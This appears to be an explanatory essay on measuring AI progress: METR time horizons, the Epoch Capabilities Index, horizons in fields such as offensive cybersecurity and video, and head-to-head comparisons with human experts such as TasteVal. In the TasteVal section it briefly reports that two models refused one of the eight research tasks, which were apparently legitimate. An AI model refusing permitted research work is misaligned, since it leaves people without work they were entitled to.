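*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than METR's baseliners, which avoids having to choose between a 50% and an 80% success rate. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 for the baseliners, but its success rate fell faster as tasks got longer. Beyond about four and a half hours, the baseliners were more reliable.

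The 1.9-month doubling time of this crossing point comes largely from geometry. If you plot the log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length, both curves become straight lines, and the crossing point moves towards infinity as the slope of the model's line approaches that of the human line. The essay presents this as a strength, because an AI that is more reliable than people at every length should have an unlimited horizon. A 50% horizon, by contrast, could become infinite only if longer tasks stopped being harder.

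It also makes the measure extremely unstable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of −0.40, compared with −0.38 for the baseliners, which put its crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The author warned against taking this figure literally and tried a stronger human baseline, in which people complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. This lowered the crossing point to 35.9 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 440 minutes against the original baseline and 39.4 against the stronger one, so changing the baseline moved Opus 4.5 from a billion times ahead of it to slightly behind.

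METR distrusts the baseliners' failures, which is one reason to doubt the original baseline. A commenter also objected that models' slopes show no consistent trend towards the human slope. The author replied that there was a trend, though it was noisy, and put more weight on the crossing points.

They also disagreed about what month-long tasks would be like. The human curve implies that people would complete only about 3% of them, which seems absurd for ordinary projects that take a month. The author replies that METR's trend may lead to tasks that are intrinsically hard as well as long, such as proving a tricky theorem. Nobody has built those tasks, so the human curve is a guess at the lengths that matter most for this measure. The measure's doublings can't represent equal gains in any case, because near the human slope a tiny improvement adds dozens of them.

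### A scale without human units

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not use human time. Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks with a form of item response theory that treats each benchmark as a single test item. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve. In Lewis's example, a model that scores 88% on a benchmark is two units above its difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below, so the models are three units apart.

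Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Overlapping results link the benchmarks together, and Epoch AI can add harder ones as older ones saturate. METR has to pay people to spend days on tasks before it can extend its scale, but Epoch AI can use any benchmark on which enough models have been tested, including ones outside software.

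A score on Epoch AI's index has no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and an earlier version of the index gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. GPT-6 Astra scores 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5, a gap four fifths as large as the one between Sonnet and GPT-5. An employer still can't tell from that what Astra can do. Epoch AI calls an index value "an abstract number" and publishes a chart that converts it back into expected benchmark scores.

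The index doesn't solve the problem of equal steps either. Its steps come from the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. Lewis accepts that another curve would give broadly similar results. He is more worried about the choice of benchmarks, because their makers design them to separate the models available at the time.

This question affects a prominent claim that AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, including the index and the logarithm of METR's horizon. The change came around 2024 with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress among these models was roughly two to three times faster than among earlier ones.

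Lewis suspects that the index and METR's horizon share a flaw, so their agreement may not confirm either one. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test multi-step reasoning, and he estimates that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite has a similar change between tasks of under a minute and longer ones. If models improved steadily but were later measured on tests that magnify differences, both charts would bend upwards. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could look the same. The fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

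*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human baselines to the index and marks several levels of human performance on the chart. Its author concedes that a single axis for people and AIs is "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. To allow for this difference in difficulty, the extended version gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one.

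## Does an hour of human work measure the same difficulty in another field?

METR doesn't expect an hour of human work to mean the same difficulty in every field. It predicts that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will span several orders of magnitude, so the same model might manage days of work in one field and minutes in another. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's suite, which consists mainly of software tasks, completes about half of the ten-hour tasks there, but it might complete a very different share of ten-hour tasks in accounting, chemistry or law.

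Even if horizons differ between fields, they might double at the same pace. If a field's horizon is always 50 times shorter than software's and both double every four months, that field reaches any given task length 5.6 doublings after software does, or just under two years later. A forecaster who knew the gap could still use METR's chart. The evidence that fields share a growth rate is much better than the evidence that they share the same horizon length, though it is also incomplete.

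### Is there a common unit of difficulty?

Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, doubts that anyone can convert the difficulty of all tasks into hours, because tasks can be hard in very different ways. Shovelling a canal across Mexico takes physical energy, factoring the first trillion digits of π takes computation, and persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine takes influence over another person. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, the mathematics of communication, and Roald Amundsen took about three years to sail the Northwest Passage, but Scholl thinks there is no coherent sense in which Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard as Shannon's.

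Scholl also points out that we don't describe differences between people this way. It would be odd to explain Isaac Newton's unusual productivity by saying that his mind had a long time horizon. Scholl thinks the problem remains even within software, because making a web page and inventing the transformer (the design behind today's language models) are both software work.

One commenter replied that METR had found an empirical regularity and didn't need a theory of difficulty. Larger language models predict text better, and better prediction correlates with a very wide range of useful abilities, although nobody derived that from first principles. Another commenter thought variation among humans was the wrong test. Working memory limits much of what people can do, but it might hardly matter for a mind with vastly more of it, so a good measure for people could be a poor one for AI and vice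 versa.

Scholl concedes that a measure can predict without being coherent. Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns, correlates with abilities that seem to have little to do with patterns. He still doubts whether horizons on METR's tasks correlate with the abilities he worries about, such as inventing better AI architectures.

That concession makes most of the dispute about data. Comparing Shannon with Amundsen shows that time isn't the same as difficulty, but the two can still be correlated even if there are many such pairs. There would be no correlation if tasks that take people longer were no harder for AI, and the correlation would be of limited use if a one-hour task in one field were as hard for AI as a fifty-hour task in another.

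### METR's nine other benchmarks

In July 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR estimated time horizons in other fields. They used nine existing benchmarks with public AI scores and human times that they could at least estimate, and ran almost no new tests. When they had scores for individual tasks or difficulty groups, they fitted METR's usual curve of success against task length. When they had only an overall percentage, they assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on METR's own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce that percentage.

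These are the main results outside METR's own suite:

| Field | Benchmarks | Source of the human times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | Kwa's usual times for such problems: 8, 20 or 40 minutes, depending on difficulty | 50 to over 200 minutes, doubling every 2–6 months |
| Contest mathematics | MATH, Mock AIME | Kwa's own attempts at 28 questions (MATH); the length of the exam (AIME) | Same range |
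| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Average of two experts' times per question | Same range |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | Length of recorded human demonstrations | 40–100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate |
| Self-driving | Tesla FSD | Distance driven, at assumed speeds | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Video questions | Video-MME | Length of the video | No meaningful horizon |

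The human times are a mixed collection, and METR described each result as fairly noisy. It also counted human failures differently across fields. On its own suite, it averaged only successful attempts. For OSWorld, MATH and AIME, it estimated the total time people would spend if they tried the task one after another until somebody succeeded. Under that rule, a one-hour task that half of people fail counts as two hours, assuming failures take as long as successes.

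This matters most for the AIME, a three-hour American mathematics exam with 15 questions. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, or about 24 minutes. It also assumed that its reference person, roughly one of the top 250 contestants in the country, has a 10% chance of solving the last question. Dividing 24 minutes by 10% gives four hours, which is longer than the exam itself. Choosing a stronger contestant would shorten the estimated task length and every model's horizon.

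The time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions agree loosely, which is encouraging. They lie within a factor of about four of each other, with METR's own suite in the middle at around 100 minutes and a four-month doubling time. But an error in human times like these could easily create or hide a difference of that size.

The gap for computer use is too large to explain that way. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than 100 minutes is only 1 to 2.5 minutes. OSWorld tests models on operating ordinary programs by looking at the screen, and it found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined. People click accurately with almost no effort, so clicking adds very little to a task's human time, but a model that misses a button can fail the whole task. METR wasn't sure that this explained the whole gap, because models also did badly on WebArena, where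 they can read a web page's structure as text. Clicking is still a good example of what Scholl had in mind, because the human time barely reflects the step that is hard for the AI.

METR thought computer use was about two years behind the fields with longer horizons, but that its horizon was growing at a similar rate. METR had no results for individual OSWorld tasks, so both estimates depend on how steeply it assumed success rates fall as tasks get longer.

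The time horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling every 20 months. That is growth of about half in a year, compared with eightfold growth if the doubling time were four months. METR used drivers' reports about Tesla's system and counted an hour of driving without the human taking over as success at a one-hour task. METR thought that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, so the figure may describe Tesla's system better than the field.

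The measure failed most clearly on video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that irrelevant footage might be hiding the effect of length, so it ran GPT-4o mini on another benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter. Doubling the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were consistent with no effect.

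Video length is a poor measure of human time, because a person can skip through a video to find the answer. METR also suggested that a question about a long film may need no more steps of reasoning than one about a short clip, whereas a longer programming task usually has more steps that can go wrong. Human time should therefore work best as a measure of difficulty in fields where extra time means extra steps that depend on each other.

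All the values in the table describe models from mid-2025 or earlier, so they are useful for comparing fields but not for judging current models. Researchers have since published newer horizons for cybersecurity and for unusual machine-learning problems, and a very large survey of ordinary work.

### Ordinary jobs, where length hardly matters

METR noted that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills its benchmarks barely test. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered far more kinds of work. The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks on which, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They then used GPT-5 to turn each task into realistic cases of about 150 words,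 and had 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answer them in at most 700 words.

The researchers recruited judges online who had at least six months' experience in the occupation, and didn't tell them that the answers came from AI. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 7 or more meant that the answer was at least minimally sufficient and that the manager could use it without edits. The first wave of data, which ran through July 2026, contains 60,845 evaluations on 6,648 tasks, and 60% of the answers passed.

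The judges also estimated how long each case would take a person, but nobody timed people doing the work. They made nearly all of these estimates after reading the AI's answers. Half of the estimates were below 2.75 hours and a tenth were above 25 hours.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in length, which means the odds fell by about 8% with each doubling, compared with about 45% on METR's suite. METR had set a minimum steepness below which it considered a horizon meaningless, and the slope in this survey is well below that minimum.

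METR needs such a minimum because its formula for the horizon is 2 to the power *a*/*b*, where *a* is the height of the success curve and *b* is its steepness. When *b* is tiny, a small change in *a* causes a huge change in the horizon. On a graph, if you raise a nearly flat line slightly, the point where it crosses the 50% mark moves a long way.

| | METR's average slope (*b* = 0.6) | Slope in the survey (*b* = 0.08) |
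|---|---|---|
| Effect on the 50% horizon of raising success by 2.5 percentage points | 12% longer | 2.4 times as long |
| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | About a fifth | About 1/140,000 |

The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their data predicts a 50% success rate for tasks that take about 100 hours and an 80% success rate for tasks that take two and a half seconds. Both numbers follow correctly from the equation, but it would be absurd to read them as a description of what these models can do. Almost no task in the survey took less than six minutes, so the 80% figure in particular is an extrapolation.

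Adding data also greatly increased the estimated horizon. In the March 2026 version, with about 17,000 evaluations, Mertens and colleagues wrote that the best models in the second quarter of 2024 had a 50% success rate on tasks of three to four hours. The equation in the later version gives about 30 hours for the same quarter. For the third quarter of 2025, it gives around 1,300 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work, far longer than any task in the survey.

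The later version estimates that the feasible task length doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend. But on the same data and tasks, the share of answers that fail halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The researchers prefer to describe progress by success rates because an almost flat curve could have an extremely short doubling time while virtually nothing new became automatable.

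Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, read the March version as validating the broad trends in METR's work. The March version supports the idea that AI is improving quickly at work outside software, but it doesn't support measuring that improvement in hours.

The slope may be shallow partly because the time estimates are poor. Errors in the estimates mix short tasks in with long ones, which flattens the curve. Mertens and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors and found that the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs. They call that implausible, and it does seem large. But people who guess durations from a 150-word description, with a finished answer in front of them, may well be wrong by a factor of two or three, which would explain part of the gap. The survey also has no tasks that take only a few seconds, but METR's slope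 was still steep when the researchers left out the shortest tasks.

The researchers think it more likely that METR's tasks are a different kind of task, with more definite right answers. Their own results by occupation suggest that the field alone isn't the explanation. Computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of −0.29 per tenfold increase in task length, close to the overall figure. That slope should have been steeper than the overall figure if length made tasks harder for AI in software more than in other fields. Jobs in the life, physical and social sciences had a slope of −0.24, and in law and healthcare the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope from zero.

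The way the survey poses its tasks may matter more. Each prompt is short and includes all the information needed, so there are no files to open or colleagues to consult, and the answer fits in a page or two. METR's long tasks are hard partly because each repair can expose another problem. A worker may estimate three days for a report because of the time it takes to read, draft and check, while a model writes it in one pass. The result is good evidence that length matters little for self-contained written work, but much weaker evidence about a three-day job in the same occupation that involves investigating something.

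Flat curves also occur outside surveys. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's comment that a flatter success curve left the model with an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes. The 50% horizon was almost eleven times the 80% horizon, about twice the ratio in the table above. METR's unit is still far more stable than the survey's, but it becomes more sensitive as curves flatten.

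### One model, three horizons

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one of them, the model has to train a program to recognise a shape from 512 points in a plane, some of which trace the shape while the rest are noise. *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026), by the benchmark's creator, applies METR's time-horizon method to these problems. GPT-4 had a horizon of 24 minutes, about six times its horizon of about 4 minutes on METR's suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times its horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite.

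The estimates of human time are too uncertain to show that AI is better at odd machine-learning problems than at METR's tasks. The problems' creator couldn't afford to pay people, so he used four AI models to predict how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores on each problem. The predictions sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. For three problems, he wrote his own guesses before looking at the models' predictions. His guesses were a third of the models' predictions for the easiest score and an eighth for the hardest.

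Correcting the predictions with his guesses lowers all the horizons by a factor of three to eight and brings them remarkably close to METR's, which he thinks is probably a coincidence. The disagreement over human times is therefore as large as the apparent gap between the two benchmarks. The benchmarks also compare AI with different people. METR's baseliners were skilled professionals who could use AI assistance on some of the longest tasks. In any case, Opus 4.6's intervals overlap, at 21.6 to 62.4 hours on WeirdML and 5.3 to 66 hours on METR's suite.

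The growth rates agree much better. On WeirdML the horizon doubled every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8), or every 5.7 months after the correction. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 is 4.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the interval for METR's figure as 107 to 161 days, or about 3.5 to 5.3 months.

WeirdML also shows that an hour can mean different things within a single benchmark. GPT-5's time horizon was shorter when the benchmark's creator required a high score for success than when he accepted a low one. If human time fully captured difficulty, the two horizons should match, because the extra time a human needs for a high score would account for the extra difficulty. The creator suggests that a researcher might take as long to reach 95% on one problem with a brilliant insight and a little code as to reach 50% on another with a lot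 of routine programming. An AI would have a huge advantage on the second. Bad predictions of human time could also produce this pattern, although he would expect some of it even with real timings.

Cybersecurity has the best newer data. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks of hacking tasks and found that the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of 6 minutes, doubling about every five months. At that time, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes on METR's software suite, about 18 times as long. Peters called the work a rough research note, and in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025) he listed clear limitations, including that the models got only one attempt.

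By spring 2026 the gap looked much smaller. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation whose results Clark quotes, used seven benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks with human times that ten security professionals helped calibrate. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.2 hours, about a quarter of its horizon on METR's suite. The doubling time was 9.8 months measured from 2019 and 5.7 months measured from 2024.

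Progress alone is unlikely to explain the jump from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours. The jump amounts to five doublings in about eight months, while both studies found doubling times of five to six months. At Peters's rate, 6 minutes would have become about 18, a tenth of what Lyptus found. Lyptus says the newest models it tested were above its trend lines, but a good part of the difference must come from the choice of tasks, the human times, and the number of tries and amount of computing the models got. Two studies of the same field can thus find similar growth rates but very different levels, just as WeirdML and METR do.

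Here are Opus 4.6's horizons on the three sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Human times | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity (Lyptus) | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 3.2 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| METR's January 2026 suite | Timed attempts and estimates | About 12 hours | 4.3 months since 2023 |
| WeirdML | Predictions by four AI models | 37.7 hours | 4.8 months since June 2023 |

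The comparison also depends on how much computing the models are allowed to use. Lyptus's three-hour figure comes from runs limited to two million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set a similar limit of 2.5 million. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) explains that without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Its horizons therefore describe what a model can do with relatively few tokens. In a separate test of simulated attacks on company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought that performance would probably still improve beyond that.

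AISI reports 80% horizons, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its horizon lengths aren't comparable with those in the table. Its growth rate can be compared with METR's 80% trend, and in February 2026 the two were close. Since late 2024, the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months on AISI's cyber tasks and every 4.2 months on METR's software tasks. AISI's estimate is better evidence than most because AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

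But three months earlier, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. At that rate it would grow 2.8-fold in a year, compared with almost sixfold if it doubled every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell by how much, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt.

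### What can a forecaster borrow from software?

A forecaster shouldn't assume that a time horizon measured in one field holds in another. Opus 4.6's horizons on three sets of tasks range from 3.2 to 37.7 hours, a factor of twelve, although all three involve computers and most involve writing code. The gap for computer use was even larger in 2025. In some other fields, a borrowed horizon would be too short. METR mentions the observation that chess engines plausibly have horizons of years, because people would need an enormous amount of analysis to match their moves.

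For digital tasks that a program can mark, it is safer to apply the growth rate to another field than the horizon length. Time horizons on METR's suite, WeirdML and both sets of cyber tasks have doubled every four to six months in recent years, even though their human times differ widely. One reason is that errors shared by all the human times don't affect the doubling time. A commenter on Scholl's essay drew a similar lesson from METR's nine benchmarks, counting them as modest evidence for doubling times of a few months across many fields and slight evidence against applying any particular length to other fields.

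Progress in these fields may be unusually fast, however. METR warned that people tend to make benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would make growth look faster than it is elsewhere. Epoch AI noted that the recent acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately trained their models and can check answers automatically. Tesla's 20-month doubling time shows that growth can be slower, and nobody has yet published a comparable trend for management or nursing.

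If a forecaster assumed that a new field had software's horizon and its true horizon was twelve times shorter, the forecast would be 3.6 doublings too early, or about 15 months at METR's 4.3 months per doubling. One decent measurement in the new field would remove most of that error and show whether longer tasks are harder for AI there at all. If they aren't, as with questions about videos or the survey's short written answers, success rates on the tasks are more informative than any figure in hours.

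## What happens when AI systems and experts do the same work?

If people and AI systems do the same task under the same conditions, researchers can compare the results directly, without converting them into hours. The method also works in fields where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. But researchers still have to choose the people, the budget, the tools, the number of attempts and the judge, and each choice can change who wins.

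### The winner can depend on the time limit

In 2024, METR compared AI systems with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven problems that later became part of its time-horizon suite. It collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. One problem was to speed up a *kernel*, a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU). METR scored solutions on a scale where 0 matched its starting code and 1 matched a strong solution it had prepared in advance.

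| Total time per problem | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agent scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best AI agent |

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which helped most when time was short. People made better use of extra time, but even with eight hours they didn't outperform the agents on every problem. On the kernel problem, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

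The two-hour result alone would suggest that AI was far ahead of experts and the 32-hour result alone would suggest the opposite, so "matches an expert" has no definite meaning without a stated time limit.

The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts. People made four eight-hour attempts at a problem, and only the best one counted. Agents could divide their time into many shorter runs, which can help a lot. If a half-hour run has a 10% chance of finding an excellent solution, sixteen runs have an 81% chance of finding at least one. But this is useful only if the excellent solution is easy to recognise. A program can pick the fastest of sixteen kernels in minutes, but someone would have to read all sixteen drafts of a research plan to find the best.

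Experts' scores also depend on their tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let people use language models on the RE-Bench problems, so the human scores reflect experts with access to 2024 AI assistants. The same people would probably do better with current assistants. Banning assistants would make the human score more stable over time, but less representative of what experts can achieve at work.

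RE-Bench's results are too old to show how current models compare with experts. *TasteVal* cites a July 2026 METR study that compares costs instead of time. Agents in that study approached the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on optimisation problems close to those at the frontier of AI.

### Testing research taste

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research built *TasteVal* to test a part of research that coding benchmarks mostly miss. They define *research taste* as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* supplies the problems, so it tests only how well a system designs experiments and interprets the results.

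The study splits the work in two to separate taste from programming skill. The person or model being tested acts as the Researcher, describing experiments in words but never writing or running the code. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, acts as the Coder, programming each experiment, running it and reporting the results. The Coder isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model.

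Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that solutions can't leak into models' training data, but they published another task that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion, taken from web pages in nine languages. The Coder then trains a small language model on the selection. The score is the model's average prediction error across the languages, with each language weighted equally. The pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving every language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text four or five times, and the Researcher has to find out whether that helps more than it hurts.

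Each attempt, whether by a person or a model, ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used for training AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Time spent thinking while the chip is idle counts only towards the 120 hours.

The 24 human experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about their task's field and writing a short review. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt was used as the expert score. The 20 models generally made six attempts per task, and their results were averaged.

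### How far ahead is the best model?

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. When their final scores differ, Jaffe and Sherburn use the lower one, and compare the lower scorer's whole budget with the time the other needed to reach that score.

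| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5 therefore beat the expert mark. A model that reached the expert's final score in 17 of the 40 hours would get roughly the same multiplier. Fable 5.1 may also have beaten the mark, but its interval includes 1. Both models refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. Scoring everyone on the other seven tasks barely changed either result.

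The intervals are wide because a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. A multiplier of 2.3 is an average over a few very uneven results, so it doesn't imply that Opus 5.5 will be about twice as efficient as an expert on any particular problem.

Even this comparison is partly indirect. A model that passes the expert's best score gets credit for reaching that score early, but not for how far it exceeds it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare recent frontier models, such as Fable 5.1, with Opus 5.0 and multiply the resulting ratio by Opus 5.0's ratio to the experts. This captures more of the differences between strong models, but any error in Opus 5.0's ratio carries over to theirs.

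Models improved much more slowly on the other measure, the *performance multiplier*, which compares final scores and ignores how quickly anyone reached them. It doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no clear acceleration. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (interval 1.7 to 5.0).

The two measures can disagree because extra computing often brings diminishing returns. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40, while a model needs 40 hours to reach 0.95. The model's performance multiplier is 0.95, which suggests near-expert performance, but its compute multiplier is only 0.5 because the expert reached the same score in half the time. A small improvement in the model's final score could double its compute multiplier. The performance multiplier is more useful for judging the quality of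 the finished work, while the compute multiplier matters more when chips are scarce.

Attempts with equal computing also differed in cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time and all the AI agents involved. An attempt by an expert cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. That includes pay at $119 an hour, so it covers at most 77 hours of paid work. With equal spending, the model could probably do considerably better, either by taking the best of many attempts or by thinking longer in each.

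Longer thinking seemed to help. In one test, Opus 5.0 had to keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its compute multiplier rose by 38% and its cost by 53%, although the interval for the improvement included zero. The model often predicted a numerical result before running an experiment and listed the conditions under which it would stop the experiment early.

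### What the experts still did better

In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied when they reran the same experiment, so they could ignore any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. It also tended to combine several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually made one change at a time.

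Recent models use long time budgets better than older ones. Fable 5.1 improved its test score after 30 hours of computing in 43% of attempts, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often found one workable solution and spent the remaining time adjusting its settings. This weakness put agents behind people at 32 hours on RE-Bench, and it has shrunk but not disappeared.

Models also depended on being told how their work would be scored. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that withheld the scoring method and the validation data. On these tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, and they would probably have done worse without them too. Still, frontier research rarely comes with a reliable score, so a model's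 lead on the normal tasks might not carry over to it.

The benchmark shows no human lead in invention, perhaps because good results on these tasks don't require any. Fable 5.0 classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a component that didn't already exist in the literature. It also found none in about 1,600 experiments from the models' best attempts. The human experts' solutions had no new components either. Of those solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% changed a component's structure.

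Separating the Researcher from the Coder could also have put either the models or the human experts at a disadvantage. Opus 4.8 scored about the same when it did both jobs, with a multiplier of 0.80 compared with 0.84. This suggests the split didn't hurt models much, but it doesn't show whether the split hurt the human experts more, since they might be used to reading and changing the code themselves.

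### Is the best attempt a fair picture of an expert?

The 24 experts worked on eight tasks, with an average of three experts per task. Suppose the three experts on a task are equally able and their results differ only by luck. A model of the same ability would then have a one-in-four chance of beating the best of them. It would fail to do so in three attempts out of four, and people might report that it was "below expert level".

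The size of the effect depends on how much experts' results vary. If we assume that results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two, the best of three attempts is on average about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical one. Opus 5.5 would then have about four times the compute efficiency of a typical expert, and Opus 4.8, which fell short of the mark at 0.84, would have about 1.5 times that of a typical expert. The best of two attempts would be about 1.5 times as efficient as a typical one, so the mark is harder to reach on tasks that more people tried.

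On the recent trend, a factor of 1.8 corresponds to about two and a half months of progress. At the earlier pace of one doubling every 14 months, it would have been about a year. The rule therefore matters less for the date on which models pass experts than it would have a few years ago, but it still matters a great deal for claims about a particular model.

There are good reasons to use the best attempt. METR found that some of its baseliners gave up or lacked the right expertise, and including their attempts in an average would make experts look weaker than they are. AI companies also care more about their best researchers than their average ones, because everyone can use a good training method once one person has found it.

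But the best attempt also benefits the most from luck, so the winner might not do as well a second time. A model's result is averaged over several attempts, so it doesn't benefit from luck in this way. The human mark also combines the winning attempts on eight different tasks, much as the expert score on GPQA combines the work of a panel of specialists. Perhaps no single person could match it on all eight.

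For the people tested, "exceeds our expert baseline" is therefore a stronger claim than "beats a typical expert". It is weaker than "beats the best AI researchers", because those 24 people may not include the best researchers. The claim also doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on or running experiments across thousands of chips.

### When people have to judge the results

A program can't score every part of research. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

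According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article quotes METR's description of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article doesn't define the bar, which may be a minimum standard that an evaluation could meet without being useful to METR. It is therefore safer to conclude that the designs improved than that they became borderline useful.

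Newsroom America gives no figure for people who designed evaluations under the same conditions, which makes this result harder to interpret. If experienced researchers with the same time and instructions also rarely produced anything useful, the models' failure would be weak evidence of a gap between models and experts. The evidence would be strong if half of the researchers' designs were useful.

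Scoring arguments raises a different problem, because somebody has to decide the right scores. If people set the reference scores, a human may agree with them partly because of shared training and taste, and a model could lose marks for disagreeing even when its criticism was sound. The human lead still means something, since a research organisation may well want judgement its own staff would endorse, but agreement with experts isn't quite the same as being right. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

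GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, uses human judges on a much wider range of work. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their jobs, and other professionals compared a person's finished work with a model's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested at launch, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These scores are too old to indicate how well current models perform, but they show how quickly results on this test rose.

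If a score counts ties as wins, two equally good professionals who sometimes tie will each score above 50%. If they tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win 45% and score 55%. The percentage also ignores the size of each win. A model that writes slightly clearer reports than an expert nine times out of ten and makes a disastrous mistake in the tenth would score 90%, though few employers would prefer it.

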